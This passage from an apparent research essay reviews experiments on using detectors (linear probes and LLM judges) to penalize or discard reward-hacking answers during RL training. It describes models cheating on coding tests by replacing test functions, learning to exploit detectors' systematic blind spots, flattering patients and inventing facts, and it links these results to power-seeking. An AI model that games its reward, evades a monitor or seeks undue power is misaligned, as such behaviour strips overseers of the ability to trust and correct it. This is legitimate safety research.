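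The formula also predicts more cheating with the 70% detector than with the 90% one, but the three runs with each detector did not show this. A noisy penalty slows learning, so the model may not have had time to learn the loophole. In a larger follow-up experiment, described next, models did cheat more when the detector made more random errors.

### Random errors and learned errors

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used ten runs per setting, 400 training steps instead of 200, and Qwen3 235B as the judge. They trained the main probe on examples of deception and flattery from other datasets, since a developer may not know in advance what form cheating will take.

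Most runs with these two detectors still ended in cheating. After training, coding performance was only slightly above its starting level with the judge and slightly below it with the probe. Detectors with random errors did at least as well as these learned ones, even when less accurate.

Comparing accuracy alone could be unfair, because accuracy depends on how many of the test answers involve cheating. The table therefore includes *J*, calculated from the recall and false alarm rates that Wong and colleagues report for their learned detectors before training.

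| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | False alarms | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Probe trained on other data | 76% | 51% | 10% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 86% | 67% | 4% | 0.64 |
| Random errors | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |

The judge did no better than the 70% detector. It should have done clearly better if only the number of errors mattered, so the pattern of its errors must matter too. Training can reinforce kinds of cheating that a detector repeatedly misses, but random misses don't favor any particular kind. Some models did learn to exploit flaws in the detectors that penalized them.

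Two judges with nearly the same test results also led to different outcomes. GLM 5.1 had 85% accuracy and 67% recall, almost the same as Qwen3 235B's. But after training, models penalized by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those penalized by Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, although Wong and colleagues tested only four. Reasoning before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

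Detectors can also share weaknesses. In three runs penalized by the Qwen3 235B judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30–34% on the same answers, so a developer who used one of them as an independent check would have missed much of the cheating.

A probe trained on cheating answers from the same loophole worked much better. It was 94% accurate and suppressed cheating, including in runs that had not supplied its training data. This may explain why the first experiment's probe succeeded, since its training data also came from these loopholes. However, to build such a probe, a developer must first let a model learn to cheat and then label the results.

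Systematic errors don't always lead to exploitation. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B model trained to earn a GPT-4o judge's approval on factual questions. Its judged accuracy on a separate test rose from about 5% to 95%, but only 6.7% of the answers the judge accepted contained the reference answer. Three other models and other combinations of rewards showed nothing unusual. However, this judge supplied a reward instead of a penalty.

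Some systematic errors may help prevent cheating. In the first experiment, the judge's accuracy on test examples was 67% when only successful cheating counted as cheating, but 84% when attempts also counted. Many of its apparent false alarms were therefore answers that replaced the test function without benefiting from it. Penalizing these answers could stop the behavior before it starts to earn reward. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may have detected similar precursors to successful cheating.

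### How strong the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues tried penalties of half, one and two times the reward for a correct answer. They also varied the detection threshold and tested penalties proportional to the detector's score. Stronger penalties generally led to less cheating. The weakest penalties did nothing to prevent cheating, and the model learned to cheat without needing to evade the detector first. This fits the calculation above, because when the penalty is small, cheating earns more reward than the penalty removes, even if the detector catches it.

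Very strong penalties caused a different kind of failure. With a double-strength penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that made no serious attempt at the problem. The average penalty in this setting was close to the reward for a correct answer, so training mainly rewarded lowering the probe's score. This resembles optimization against a reward model, as expected for a very large penalty weight, but it made the model less useful and did not make it cheat more.

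In another run, a probe with a low threshold initially flagged about 60% of answers, all of them false alarms because the model never began to cheat. By the end of training, the probe flagged almost nothing. Its recall on a fixed set of cheating answers had also fallen from 89% to 48%, because training had changed the activations it uses as input, so it had become much less likely to catch any cheating that began later.

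These experiments don't produce the smooth rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The model hardly cheats at the start, so a penalty can only prevent cheating from increasing. In the first experiment, most runs ended either with almost no cheating or with a jump to 40–60%. An average over many runs could look like a gradual curve even though few individual runs followed it. The chance of such a jump would be more useful than the average to a developer training one model.

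The chance that training ends in cheating also depends on the task. Without any detector, all ten runs on the standard problems ended in cheating, compared with six of ten on easier ones. Cheating gains the model less when it can solve more problems honestly. Doubling the length of training on the easier problems barely changed the final rates, so too little training does not explain the difference.

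### Penalizing or discarding flagged answers

Developers can also discard flagged answers, so that training neither rewards nor punishes them. This worked less well than penalizing them in the first experiment, where cheating exceeded 20% in four of the 15 runs that discarded flagged answers and one of the 15 that penalized them. With the judge, two of the three runs that discarded flagged answers failed, and none of the runs that penalized them did.

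If caught answers are simply discarded, a cheating answer that the detector misses still earns its full 3.5 points, and nothing offsets this. Better recall slows the spread of cheating, but any misses still encourage it. If caught answers are instead penalized heavily enough, they can outweigh the missed ones, provided that the detector's errors are random.

False alarms can make this worse. In one run with the probe, the detector eventually flagged more than half of all answers. The few cheating answers it missed then made up a large share of the remaining training data, and cheating spread quickly.

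More surprisingly, discarding flagged answers failed in four of ten runs in the follow-up experiment even when the detector was perfect. The detector flagged only successful cheating. It did not flag answers that replaced the test function but also solved the problem, so training rewarded them like any other correct answer. As the model replaced the function more often, it also cheated more often. Penalties discouraged this habit more effectively because they lowered the reward whenever replacing the function led to cheating.

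In the first experiment, models trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalized models at the same detector accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). With probes, discarding also avoided the change in activations that made the penalized model's cheating harder to detect, though models could still exploit errors that the probe had from the start. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend discarding when the detector is a probe, with a threshold low enough to catch most cheating. They found no such benefit for judges.

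### How far cheating resembles power-seeking

An agent that seeks power to earn points is similar to a model that cheats on tests, because in both cases the unwanted behavior can raise the task reward and a learned detector will miss some of it. The results with repeated errors are therefore relevant to power classifiers, whose mistakes also come from limited training data. A developer can't choose random errors instead. Wong and colleagues could produce them only because they already had the correct labels.

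Cheating in the coding task is a more reliable shortcut than power usually is. It earns the full reward for a correct solution on any problem, however hard, whereas an agent that gains power still has to use it to earn points. The coding experiments may therefore overstate how strongly training would favor undetected power-seeking in a typical task.

A model never needs to cheat to solve a programming problem, so penalizing cheating with a perfect detector need not make it less capable. But many ordinary tasks require some power, such as money, access or influence. Even a perfect power penalty could make an agent worse at those tasks, so a developer may have to accept a weaker penalty, under which some harmful power-seeking still increases the agent's reward.

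The biggest difference is that researchers can check whether a program works by running the real tests, whereas power labels may not track real power. If a policy learned to evade the classifier, a developer might see low scores and have no reliable way to tell that the penalty had failed.

The perfect detector failed when answers were discarded because its labels covered successful cheating but not the step that made cheating possible. Power labels can have the same gap, as with the key in the harbor story.

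Two other tasks that Wong and colleagues tested are somewhat more like power-seeking because they have no exact test for cheating. In the medical chat task, the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's incorrect suggestion. In the other, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. The researchers counted a biography as cheating if it was highly detailed but the reference text supported less than 20% of its claims. This cutoff is reasonable, but another team could have chosen a different one, just as it could when measuring power.

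The basic probe did not prevent models from agreeing with incorrect suggestions or cheating in biographies. Lowering its threshold, using easier problems and discarding flagged answers instead of penalizing them reduced agreement with incorrect suggestions by 22 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole. The same changes reduced cheating in biographies by only 9 points. That probe had caught 68% of cheating in test examples, but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during training. A stronger judge with a lower threshold eliminated cheating in the biographies.

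These results suggest that careful design can help even without an exact test. But the researchers used labeled examples of each behavior to set the thresholds, and the experiments all used one small model that answered without reasoning first. A developer trying to limit power-seeking would have fewer reliable examples and might be training a much more capable agent.

Researchers could run a more direct test in the MACHIAVELLI games. They could train one agent with a learned power classifier as its penalty model, and another with the true annotations after flipping some at random to match the classifier's recall and false alarm rate. If the first agent ended up with more labeled power at the same game score, the difference would measure how much more power an agent gains when the penalty's errors are systematic rather than random.
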